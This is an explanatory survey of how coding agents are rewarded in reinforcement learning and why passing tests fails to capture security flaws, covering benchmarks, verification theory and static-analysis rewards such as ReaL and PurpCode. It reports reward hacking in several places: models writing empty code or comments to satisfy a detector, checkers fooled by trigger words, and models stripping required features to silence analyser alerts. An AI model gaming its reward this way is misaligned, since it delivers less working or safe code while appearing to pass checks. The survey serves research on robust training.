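# Rewarding AI agents for the absence of flaws that tests do not show

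## How coding agents are rewarded, and what passing tests leaves out

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. Its developers first train the model to predict text, including a good deal of source code, and later improve it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests. Tests show whether a program does what its users want, but they give little information about what else it does, such as whether it lets a stranger read a private database. Training on test results alone therefore does not directly discourage that kind of flaw. Researchers have responded with rewards that also depend on the absence of flaws, using code analysers, learned judges, automated attacks and records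 of what an agent accessed or changed while it worked.

### From task to update

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. Each cycle begins with a task, which is a written request, often accompanied by a repository (the files that make up a software project). The model then makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, which may be a single function or a few hundred edits and commands. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing the next output or action. A reward signal gives the rollout a numerical score, and an update adjusts the model's internal weights to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable. The model is never shown a correct answer, and the score is its only feedback.

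Many studies of secure code train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored against the others. If three of eight attempts pass their tests and earn 1, while five fail and earn 0, the average reward is 0.375. A passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and a failing one is 0.375 below it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives scores of about +1.29 and −0.77. The update raises the probability of the text in the passing attempts and lowers it for the failing ones, usually with a small penalty for drifting far from the starting model. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In the example above, all three passing attempts score +1.29, even if one of them contains a serious security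 hole.

### Why tests became the standard reward

A unit test runs a piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Running the test takes few resources and no human reader, and the result is repeatable. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the field widely regards the pass/fail result of a test suite as the most reliable reward for tasks set in real repositories, and that automated pipelines can produce such suites in bulk. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, makes its training tasks from the public history of projects on GitHub. Its pipeline finds a change that resolved a reported problem, separates the repair from the accompanying tests, and restores the project to its earlier, faulty state. The agent must then produce its own repair, and a script runs the tests. A task qualifies only if the script fails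 on the faulty project and passes when the original repair is applied.

That condition ensures that the tests react to the reported problem, but not that they catch other faults an agent's repair may introduce. Some set-ups reward the fraction of tests passed, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did for the functional half of its reward, but this partial credit still measures only function.

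### A lookup that passes every test

Consider a function that takes a customer's name and returns the matching rows from a database. A model might write it like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
rows = db.execute(query)
```

The code pastes the name into a line of SQL, the language in which programs query databases, and sends the whole string to the database. The tests use Ada, Grace and a name that no customer has, and they all pass because the code returns the right rows each time. But nothing in that string marks which characters the programmer wrote and which a user typed. Some characters have a meaning in SQL, so a user who enters them can change the query and reach data unrelated to the lookup. Even an ordinary name like O'Brien would probably cause an error, since the apostrophe ends the quoted name early. A tester who happened to try O'Brien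 would notice that something was wrong, but the names in these tests don't expose the flaw.

The usual remedy is a parameterised query:

```python
rows = db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", [name])
```

Here the question mark is a placeholder, and the code passes the name separately. The query's structure comes only from the fixed text, so the database treats whatever the user typed as a value to compare with the names in the table. Both versions return the same results on the three tested names, so they earn the same reward, and GRPO gives neither an advantage over the other.

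If the reward doesn't depend on whether code is secure, other influences determine whether an agent writes it securely, including the code already in the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. When that code was insecure, the share of secure implementations was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The effect depends heavily on the setting. In a second experiment, where agents wrote small web applications alongside unrelated ones, insecure neighbours lowered the share by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours. Failure to recognise vulnerabilities explains only part of the insecure code, because agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when the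 researchers asked them to review their own vulnerable code.

### Counting programs that work and are also secure

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American organisation MITRE, numbers types of software weakness, including the flaw in the lookup. SQL injection is CWE-89, and path traversal, where input leads a program to a file outside the intended folder, is CWE-22. When an automated check looks for such weaknesses, a false positive is clean code that it flags, and a false negative is flawed code that it passes. (Writers on test rewards often use the terms the other way round. For the Qwen Team, a false positive is a wrong solution that passes.) Because a policy can gain reward from these errors, a rising reward does not establish that its programs are getting safer. To establish that, researchers need a held-out measure, a separate test that measures the real property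 and is never used in the reward.

The measure has to cover function and security together, because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*). *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests both on the same program. It has 119 short tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each task has functional tests and a security test that runs the program on an input designed to trigger the weakness. The functional-security rate for a single attempt (Func-Sec@1) is the share of programs that pass both kinds of test. For several attempts, suppose *b* of *n* sampled programs pass both. The chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* include at least one of those *b* is 1 − C(*n*−*b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. For *k* = 1 this reduces to *b*/*n*.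 Averaging this chance over the tasks gives Func-Sec@*k*.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, applied the benchmark to 32 models from seven families, with 100 programs per task and model. Newer models wrote more secure code, but among the newest flagship models, between 13% and 28% of all programs worked and still failed the security test. From Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The share that were also secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two barely changed. With fifty attempts, the gap narrowed in every family, so the models can often write a secure program even when their first attempt is not secure. This matters for training because GRPO can reinforce a secure program only if one appears among the rollouts.

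### The gap in real projects

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks that are harder than writing short functions. The tasks are set in open-source repositories that average more than 200,000 lines. Each task starts from a change that fixed a real vulnerability. The pipeline goes back to the version before the fix, removes the affected feature, and generates a request that describes only what the feature should do. The functional tests come from the older version and the security tests from the fix. A task counts as valid only if the original, vulnerable code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, while the fixed code passes both. So for every task, code that a person wrote for actual use passes the functional tests while still containing the vulnerability. The tasks cover 79 CWEs according to the paper,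 or 77 according to Le and colleagues.

Some of the security holes are hard to spot even in the code. In one task the agent had to write the password check for Django, a widely used web framework. Its version skipped the slow hashing step for accounts without a usable password. The difference in response time could let an outsider work out which usernames exist, but a test that compares return values would still pass.

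In that study, the agent that most often produced working code was Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent software. Its code worked on 57.0% of tasks and was both working and secure on 11.8%. Function has since improved much faster than security. In the paper on FALCON, a reward built on demonstrated exploits, Le and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode agent passed 93.01% of tasks on function (173 solutions) and 28.49% on security (53 solutions), where a security pass again requires working code. The surrounding software makes a large difference. Averaged over three such agents, the same model passed 68.8% on function and 20.3% on security.

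Newer figures come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools and so has an interest in the subject. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% on function and 37.4% on security, while GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1%. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches, 67 were secure. These figures are not exactly comparable with those for GPT-5.4, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks with unreasonably strict security tests and removes solutions that the model had memorised (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Before the company removed the memorised solutions, Fable 5.1 scored 93.9% and 41.3%.

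The pattern also appears in other languages and on another benchmark. Wu and colleagues ran six agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent passed both the functional and security tests on only 25.1%. Results varied sharply by type of weakness. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks passed both sets of tests, compared with 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the risk was exposing information. Checking array bounds is part of writing careful code anyway, but which data a response may reveal depends on a policy that the request never stated. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may have produced this pattern. That is plausible, but they did not compare training methods.

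*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), a study in which agents implemented network protocols, offers weak evidence that tests can make code less secure. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's web-protocol program succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work from, and 42% of the time when it repaired its code until all the functional tests passed. The evidence is weak because the rate was 25% again in a further setting. The study shows more clearly that tests can miss flaws. Three Kimi-2.6 programs for reassembling fragmented data passed the full public test suite, but most attacks on them succeeded because none of the programs checked for overlapping fragments. The tests rewarded correct reassembly, while the secure response was to refuse to reassemble fragments that overlapped.

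SusVibes consists of features that human programmers once got wrong, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases, so these results don't show how common such flaws are in everyday agent-written code. On a different set of 48 tasks, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 scored 94.2% on function and 86.7% on function and security together. The code for six tasks, though, was insecure in all five sessions.

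Asking for secure code helps, but unevenly. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate by 21.5 points, to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only 1.1 points. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet list the likely weaknesses before starting on SusVibes tasks, its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but functional correctness fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Reminders therefore leave much of the gap in place, which is one reason to look to training.

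### Leaks and side effects

Besides producing vulnerable code, an agent can leak information or cause side effects while it works. This is as true of computer-use agents, which operate browsers and desktop programs, as it is of coding agents. A leak happens when information reaches someone who should not have it, as when an agent copies a customer's password into a public bug report. A side effect is a change to the agent's surroundings that the task did not call for, such as deleting a folder of photographs to free disk space. Test suites are poorly suited to catching either because, as the Qwen Team notes, test-based rewards evaluate only the final state of the repository. An agent that fixed a bug but also sent the project's access keys to an outside server would leave the same files as one that only fixed the bug, and would earn the same reward.

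## Why the absence of a flaw is hard to reward

Developers could try to reward security directly, by giving a rollout a higher reward if its code lets no attacker in and the agent leaks and destroys nothing. But nobody can observe these things the way they observe a passed test. One bad run is enough to show a violation, meaning an instance of the flaw that should be absent. The claim that no violation exists, however, covers every run the program could ever make, and a training procedure has to compute its reward from finite evidence. The procedure therefore rewards the agent when no violation has been found, which does not establish that none exists. Each step of this argument is roughly right but has exceptions that affect how researchers can design a reward.

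### Violations that one run can show

The premise that one bad run is enough to prove a flaw holds for the customer lookup. If a tester enters a single name and gets back other customers' rows, the flaw is there, however many other runs behave well. Specialists in program verification call a requirement that rules out such runs a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An observer must be able to detect the "bad thing" that a safety property forbids in finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A network write after a file read meets both conditions, and so does a crash.

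Someone or something still has to recognise the bad thing when it happens, and testers call this an oracle. The oracle for a crash is simple because the operating system reports the failure. The lookup is harder because returning a customer's rows is a violation only if the person asking had no right to see them, and the rows don't show whether they had that right.

No finite run can show that a system has violated certain requirements, such as the rule that every request eventually gets an answer. An observer who has waited an hour can't rule out an answer in the next minute. Testers get around this by setting a time limit, which a finite run can violate, but the requirement is then slightly different.

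### Violations that only a comparison can show

Suppose a program holds a secret number and prints 7. That run doesn't show whether the 7 depends on the secret, so the tester has to run the program again with a different secret and the same public inputs. If the program makes no random choices and now prints 8, information about the secret has reached the output. Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs never alter public outputs. In Goguen and Meseguer's definition, developed for computer security, deleting every command from users with high clearance must not change anything that users with low clearance see.

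Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements like this one. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and a program satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*, where *T* is the set of all runs the program can make. A checker can therefore take the runs one at a time. A hyperproperty is a set **H** of acceptable *sets* of runs, and the program satisfies it if *T* ∈ **H**, which can depend on how the runs relate to each other. Refuting the simple form of noninterference takes two runs, as *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) points out. Likewise, one slow login attempt doesn't reveal the timing flaw in Django's password check unless there is another attempt to compare it with.

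A tester can check noninterference by running two copies of the program with the same public inputs and different secrets, and treating any difference in their public outputs as a violation. This turns a requirement on pairs of runs into a requirement on single runs of the doubled program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works with *k* copies for any safety hyperproperty whose violations can be shown with *k* runs. For a deterministic program, a reward procedure can therefore look for breaches of noninterference much as it looks for crashes, if someone has marked which inputs are secret.

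The method has limits. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into *k* shares and can output one share at a time. Each run looks harmless, but all *k* together reveal the secret, and if *k* can be any number, no fixed number of copies is enough. Random choices cause a different problem, because two runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) discusses a version of noninterference that allows for this by requiring that for any two runs there is a third, with the public behaviour of the first and the secret inputs of the second. No finite collection of runs can refute that, because the missing third run might still occur. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, so an agent that acts differently after seeing a different password may only have sampled differently. A tester would need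 many runs with each password to find out.

Judging an agent's side effects requires comparing what happened with a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an agent deletes a folder during its task. If a scheduled clean-up would have removed the folder that evening anyway, the deletion changed little. If not, the agent may have destroyed someone's work. Even a complete record of the run isn't enough to judge the deletion, because someone still has to choose the baseline.

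### Why testing cannot cover every run

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic statement that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a machine at his university that could multiply two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

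The claim that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that trying every input can prove a function correct if it has finitely many inputs, and that even when there are infinitely many, tests show whether the function is correct on the inputs they cover. Testing a date function on every day within 10,000 years of today takes about seven million cases, which a modern computer can run easily.

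Dijkstra argued that testing is hopeless as long as one treats the program as a black box, a condition that the slogan leaves out. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he doubted that automatic generators of test cases, which modern reward pipelines also use, would help, because a sample can miss whole classes of critical inputs. He proposed studying the program's internal structure until one can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must. The parameterised query allows this kind of argument. Because its SQL text is fixed, the same short reasoning covers O'Brien and every other name, provided the database library works as documented.

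### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even if reading the code can succeed where testing fails, for many kinds of flaw no algorithm can read any program and always report correctly whether it contains the flaw. Rice (1953) proved this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In its usual modern form, the theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

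No algorithm can perfectly detect whether a program has a flaw such as printing a password. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, which no algorithm can answer in every case. For any program A, we can build a second program that runs A silently to the end and then prints the password. The second program has the flaw exactly when A finishes, so a perfect detector would tell us whether A finishes.

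Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not its text, so an analyser can decide whether a program pastes a variable into a string of SQL. The theorem rules out only a method that gives a correct answer for every program. It allows an analyser that can return "don't know", or one that accepts only programs written in a restricted style. Rice himself remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". However, he also showed that the difficulty remains when only programs that always finish are considered. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but a real computer has so many possible states that this is little help in practice. The theorem in this form doesn't cover the timing flaw in Django, because two programs can compute the same results at different speeds, although the halting problem makes many questions about running time undecidable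 too.

The theorem is also consistent with the asymmetry in the original argument. For a flaw that a finite run can show, a search that gives every input more and more time will eventually find a bad run if one exists, and will otherwise never stop.

*The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem in a footnote as independent support for its view that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The theorem does support this view, but only to a limited extent, because a reward procedure only has to evaluate the programs that one policy writes, which are far from arbitrary, and it can leave the difficult ones undecided. The resources needed to gather evidence and the lack of a precise definition of a flaw are more pressing obstacles.

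### Proof, and the specification it needs

A formal proof is the exception to the claim that finite evidence can't establish absence, because a proof is a finite text that covers every run. In a small example from Dijkstra's notes, two lines of a program halve a number *d* and then, if *d* is no larger than another number *r*, subtract *d* from *r*. He shows that if 0 ≤ *r* < *d* holds before these lines, it also holds after them. Halving *d* leaves 0 ≤ *r* < 2*d*. If *d* ≤ *r*, subtracting *d* from *r* makes 0 ≤ *r* < *d* true again. If *d* > *r*, it is already true. As long as the halving is exact, this reasoning covers every pair of values.

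Software such as Lean can check every step of a proof mechanically, and a training procedure can reward an agent when the check succeeds. This rewards the absence of flaws, but only those that the formal statement rules out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, notes that Lean's core certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. The survey cites an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous and unprovable statements. Automatic translation into formal language doesn't remove this problem. One system that formalised answers before proving them reached a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

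For the customer lookup, it is feasible to specify that the structure of the query must not depend on the name. Writing a specification is much harder when the danger is exposing information and the request doesn't state the rules for access. *The Verification Horizon* observes that people often can't spell out everything they expect until a counterexample reveals an omission. In the Django case, for example, a proof that the password check always returns the right answer would not cover how long the check takes unless the specification mentioned time. And if the policy writes the specification as well as the program, it could earn its reward by proving that the program meets a weak specification.

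Proofs also take work. Dijkstra admitted that the length of his proof about a simple loop infuriated him, and he didn't expect programmers to supply one for every loop. Automation can reduce that labour, but someone still has to check that the specification describes the intended behaviour.

### What a report of "no finding" is worth

Without a proof, the reward depends on a detector that sometimes errs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 60% of flawed programs and 10% of clean ones, and that a program earns 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise. Clean programs then earn 0.9 on average and flawed ones 0.4, a difference of 0.5. In general, if TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of flawed programs flagged and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of clean programs flagged, the difference is

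(1 − FPR) − (1 − TPR) = TPR − FPR.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, *J*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what it implies for GRPO, the training method described earlier. Their "positives" are accepted answers, but *J* comes out the same. Let *p* be the probability that the policy produces a bad attempt, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and η the learning rate. In their idealised model, *p* changes at the rate

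−η · (*J* / σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)².

If *J* is positive, training eliminates bad attempts. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, bad attempts take over. With the invented detector and half the attempts flawed, σ is about 0.48 and *J*/σ is about 1.05. A perfect detector would give 2, so training with the invented one would be about half as fast at that point. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

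Even a mediocre detector would therefore seem to be enough eventually, but this calculation assumes that every flawed program has the same 60% chance of being caught. Suppose instead that the detector always catches one form of the flaw and never catches another, and that 60% of the flawed programs the policy currently writes take the first form. Programs with the second form earn 1 every time, while clean programs still earn 0.9. *J* is −0.1 for the second form, so training favours it over clean code.

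Across the studies they survey, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A detector's average error rate, measured before training, is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will remain as the policy overoptimises and changes what it writes.

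### Rare triggers and people who look for them

Random tests can easily miss a flaw that few inputs trigger. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers a flaw, and a tester tries 100 inputs at random. The chance that none of them triggers it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. After 1,000 tests, the chance of missing the flaw is still 37%, and a tester needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. If only one input in a million triggers the flaw, the tester needs about three million tests for the same chance.

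This also makes the reward erratic. If all eight rollouts in a GRPO group contain this flaw and the tester tries 100 fresh inputs on each, every rollout passes in about 45% of such groups, and the model learns nothing about the flaw from them. In nearly all the others, the programs in which the tester happens to find the flaw lose reward, while equally flawed ones gain it.

Random testing gives a fair estimate of how often a program fails on random inputs. That may be good enough for an ordinary bug, since a fault that affects one request in 1,000 is a nuisance whose frequency is known. But attackers choose their inputs, and one who knows which input triggers a flaw can send it on the first attempt and as often as they like, no matter how rarely it would come up at random. Attackers can also learn from each failure, and they need to succeed only once.

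Gupta and Joshi had an automated attacker search for incorrect patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. In the FALCON paper, Le and colleagues likewise found that stronger attackers and more attempts led to more successful attacks on programs. A verdict of "none found" therefore depends on who looked and for how long. A tester who knows to try an apostrophe will break the customer lookup at once, so the 90% figure applies only to blind testing.

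### Paying or withholding when the evidence is inconclusive

Often a check neither finds a flaw nor gives convincing evidence that there is none, but the training procedure still has to assign a reward. For example, an attack script may fail to start or never reach the code it was meant to test.

FALCON gives a security reward of 1 even when the verdict is uncertain or there is no usable evidence. The reward falls to zero only when a fixed rule detects a violation in a running program. The system's reports distinguish a program that survived its attacks from one that was never properly attacked, but both receive the same reward in training. Le and colleagues chose this because repeatedly penalising correct code would push the policy towards over-defensive programs that work less well. They also state that a clearance means no violation was observed and is not proof of safety.

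The opposite rule would withhold reward until a checker has cleared the program of flaws. This resembles Dijkstra's advice to write programs whose correctness people can establish, since a policy would get no reward for code that nobody can assess. But the policy would also get no reward for good code that the checker cannot assess, and it might learn to write programs that do as little as possible.

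Withholding the reward from inconclusive cases, rather than granting it, increases the average difference in reward between clean and flawed code exactly when flawed code is inconclusive more often than clean code. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0, and the detector flags 10% of clean programs, clears 60% and can't decide on 30%. If it flags 60% of flawed programs, clears 10% and can't decide on 30%, both rules give a difference of 0.5. If it instead flags 40% of flawed programs and can't decide on 50%, rewarding inconclusive cases gives a difference of 0.3, while withholding the reward still gives 0.5.

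Experiments don't show whether, in general, it is worse for a checker to reject correct programs or to accept wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested different mixtures of random error in a reward based on unit tests. When the checker rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, the best average test score was 0.896. With the two rates swapped, it was 0.878. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and the paper concludes that the differences don't establish a general preference. Because the errors were random, the model could not learn to cause them. A policy trained under FALCON's rule could in principle learn to write code that the attack scripts fail to reach, which would earn the full security reward whether or not it was safe.

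## Static analysis as a reward

A tester who tries inputs at random will usually miss a flaw that few inputs trigger. Static analysis doesn't depend on inputs, because it examines a program's code without running it. An analyser can spot the pasted SQL in the customer lookup without anyone trying an apostrophe, and nobody has to write a test or attack for each task. Researchers have therefore used analysers' reports as rewards. Models trained this way write code that draws far fewer reports, but it is harder to establish how much safer that code is.

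### Following data from source to sink

Analysers find injection flaws like the one in the lookup by checking whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. They start from a list of sources and a list of sinks. Sources are the places where outsiders' data enters the program, such as web form fields. Sinks are operations that can do harm when an outsider controls their input, such as the call that sends SQL to a database. If the name in the lookup comes from a web form, it is a source, and the query text in `db.execute` is a sink.

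The analyser then follows the data. The detector in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once. If the code assigned `query` twice, the rewritten version would contain `query1` and `query2`, so it is clear which value reaches each line. The detector also maps the orders in which the lines can run, including both branches of every condition. In the lookup, the data takes a short path. The program puts the name into a string, stores the string as `query`, and passes `query` to the database call.

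A path alone doesn't prove a flaw, because the program may sanitise the data (make it harmless) along the way. For example, it may convert a price limit to a number, which can't carry SQL commands. The analyser reports only the paths that lack a sanitising step. It reports nothing for the parameterised version of the lookup, because the SQL text is fixed and the name is sent separately.

Bandit, a free analyser for Python, and Semgrep, which handles many languages, mostly match suspicious patterns in the structure of the code. GitHub's CodeQL follows data across functions but takes longer to run.

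### Missing nothing or raising few false alarms

Suppose a programmer keeps the pasted SQL but first passes the name through a home-made function that deletes everything except letters and spaces. The program can no longer find O'Brien, but it is safe from injection. To confirm that, an analyser would have to determine what the function does, and by Rice's theorem no method can do this correctly for every function. An analyser designed for soundness, which means missing no flaws, will flag the program anyway. One designed for precision, which means raising few false alarms, will accept the function but may also accept a faulty one that leaves the apostrophe in.

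In training, a false positive takes reward away from some safe code, so the policy learns to avoid writing that code. This can be useful, because a policy that loses reward for home-made cleaning functions may well switch to parameterised queries, which are also easier for people to check. Yao and colleagues made their detector favour soundness to steer the model towards code that is easier to reason about.

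Avoiding what an analyser flags is harmful when the task requires it. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, fed analysers' alerts to three models while the models were writing Python programs. The study used no reinforcement learning, so it shows how models react to alerts, not what they learn from rewards. One set of tasks required web servers to accept connections from other machines, a setting that a Semgrep rule flags as risky. The rule fired in 83 cases where the model had solved the task correctly without alerts. In 79 of those cases, the model removed the required setting, although the prompt told it to put the task first.

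Neither users nor attackers could reach servers without the setting. With one way of delivering the alerts, the rate of successful attacks on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of programs that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

When a static analyzer misses a flaw, the flawed code gets the full reward. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a model-written function that decodes a login token in a way that lets an attacker run arbitrary code. CodeQL stopped tracking the data partway through and reported nothing, while Bandit and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, both flagged the function. Training a policy on CodeQL's verdicts would not discourage such functions, and would make them more common if they passed more tests than safe ones.

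### ReaL: a detector combined with unit tests

Yao and colleagues call their training method ReaL. Its detector covers 18 CWEs, including SQL injection, command injection and missing authorisation. The quality reward is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 if it reports anything. The function reward is the fraction of unit tests that the program passes. The total reward is

*r* = α · *r*(quality) + (1 − α) · *r*(function),

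where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of quality. Code that doesn't run, because of a syntax error for example, receives −1 instead.

The paper's overview describes averaging the two rewards, which corresponds to α = 0.5. A program that passes every test and draws no report earns 1. A program that passes every test but contains a reported flaw earns 0.5, and so does one that runs and draws no report but fails every test, such as a program that does nothing. The policy can therefore increase its reward by improving either component.

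Yao and colleagues early on rewarded quality alone, on tasks from Meta's PurpleLlama collection, and the model learned to write empty code or only comments. They added the function reward to prevent this simple case of reward hacking. The detector had correctly found no flaws, since an empty program contains no path from a source to a sink.

The main experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each attempt with that prediction, whereas GRPO compares each attempt with its group's average.

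The two sets of security tasks were SecCodePLT+, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing, and SafeSQL, which consists of database queries, with 339 and 85. The joint score is the share of test tasks on which the program passes all its unit tests and the detector reports nothing. The supervised models in the table learned by imitating safe reference solutions.

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Supervised | ReaL |
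|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5 billion | 0.0366 | 0.4573 | 0.3963 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3 billion | 0.1098 | 0.4573 | 0.6037 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7 billion | 0.1098 | 0.4634 | 0.6159 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5 billion | 0.2000 | 0.5527 | 0.6941 |
| SafeSQL | 3 billion | 0.2706 | 0.6824 | 0.8471 |
| SafeSQL | 7 billion | 0.5882 | 0.7294 | 0.8588 |

For the largest model, ReaL raised the number of SecCodePLT+ tasks solved in this sense from 18 to 101. Supervised training was better only for the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, and Yao and colleagues attribute this to that model's limited capacity.

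On one SafeSQL task, the smallest model learned to use placeholders before it learned the correct query condition. Early in training, it pasted the user's price limits into the query and joined two conditions with AND instead of OR. Later it used placeholders but still had the wrong condition. By the end, it had corrected the condition and was also converting the limits to numbers. In general, the quality reward levelled off before the function reward.

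### What ReaL's scores measure

The quality half of these joint scores comes from the same kind of detector as the reward, not from an independent security test, so the scores are not functional-security rates. This matters most in the comparison with supervised training. On SecCodePLT+, the supervised 7-billion-parameter model passed all the unit tests on 86.6% of tasks, compared with 75.6% for the ReaL model. ReaL had the higher joint score only because the detector cleared 82.9% of its programs, compared with 51.2% of the supervised model's.

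The 51.2% is surprising for a model that learned from safe solutions. The model may not have learned the safe practices in those solutions, or a detector designed to miss nothing may have flagged safe code written in the same style. An independent security test could distinguish between these explanations.

The same problem affects a comparison with security unit tests, which both benchmarks supply. When Yao and colleagues used those tests as the quality reward instead of the detector, the 7-billion-parameter model's joint score on SecCodePLT+ was 0.3171, about half of ReaL's. But the detector graded both models, and only ReaL had been trained against it.

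In another, more informative experiment, they rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model only for passing unit tests, so the detector could serve as a held-out measure. On SafeSQL, the share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, but the number that the detector cleared fell from 75 out of 85 to 5. False alarms probably don't explain this drop, since the same detector had cleared most of the model's programs before training. The experiment provides the comparison of training methods that Wu, Ge and colleagues' study lacked. The effect was much smaller on SecCodePLT+, where the share that the detector cleared fell from 39.0% to 34.8%.

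### Training with off-the-shelf analysers

Other researchers have used existing analysers instead of building their own. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a reward that weighted functional correctness at 0.6 and Bandit's findings at 0.4. The study was a small pilot on programming-contest puzzles, which offer few occasions for insecure code. The evaluation used 20 prompts for each version of the model, and Bandit found nothing to penalise in any output. Every program therefore received the same security score, so the pilot gives no evidence about whether the security reward works. Such a reward can teach a model only on tasks where it sometimes writes code that the analyser flags.

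*PurpCode*, by Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), is a larger project to create such tasks. The team collected about 92,000 pieces of code and kept the 7,288 that analysers confirmed as vulnerable. A language model then wrote requests likely to elicit similar code. The model being trained first learned, through supervised training, to reason about security rules before answering. The team then trained it with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts, 78,000 of them about secure code. The security reward came from Amazon's CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python.

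As in ReaL's early experiments, the model learned to write no code, because an answer without code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that an answer earned 1 only if it contained code that CodeGuru did not flag. Flagged code earned 0. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because the model also has to refuse malicious requests.

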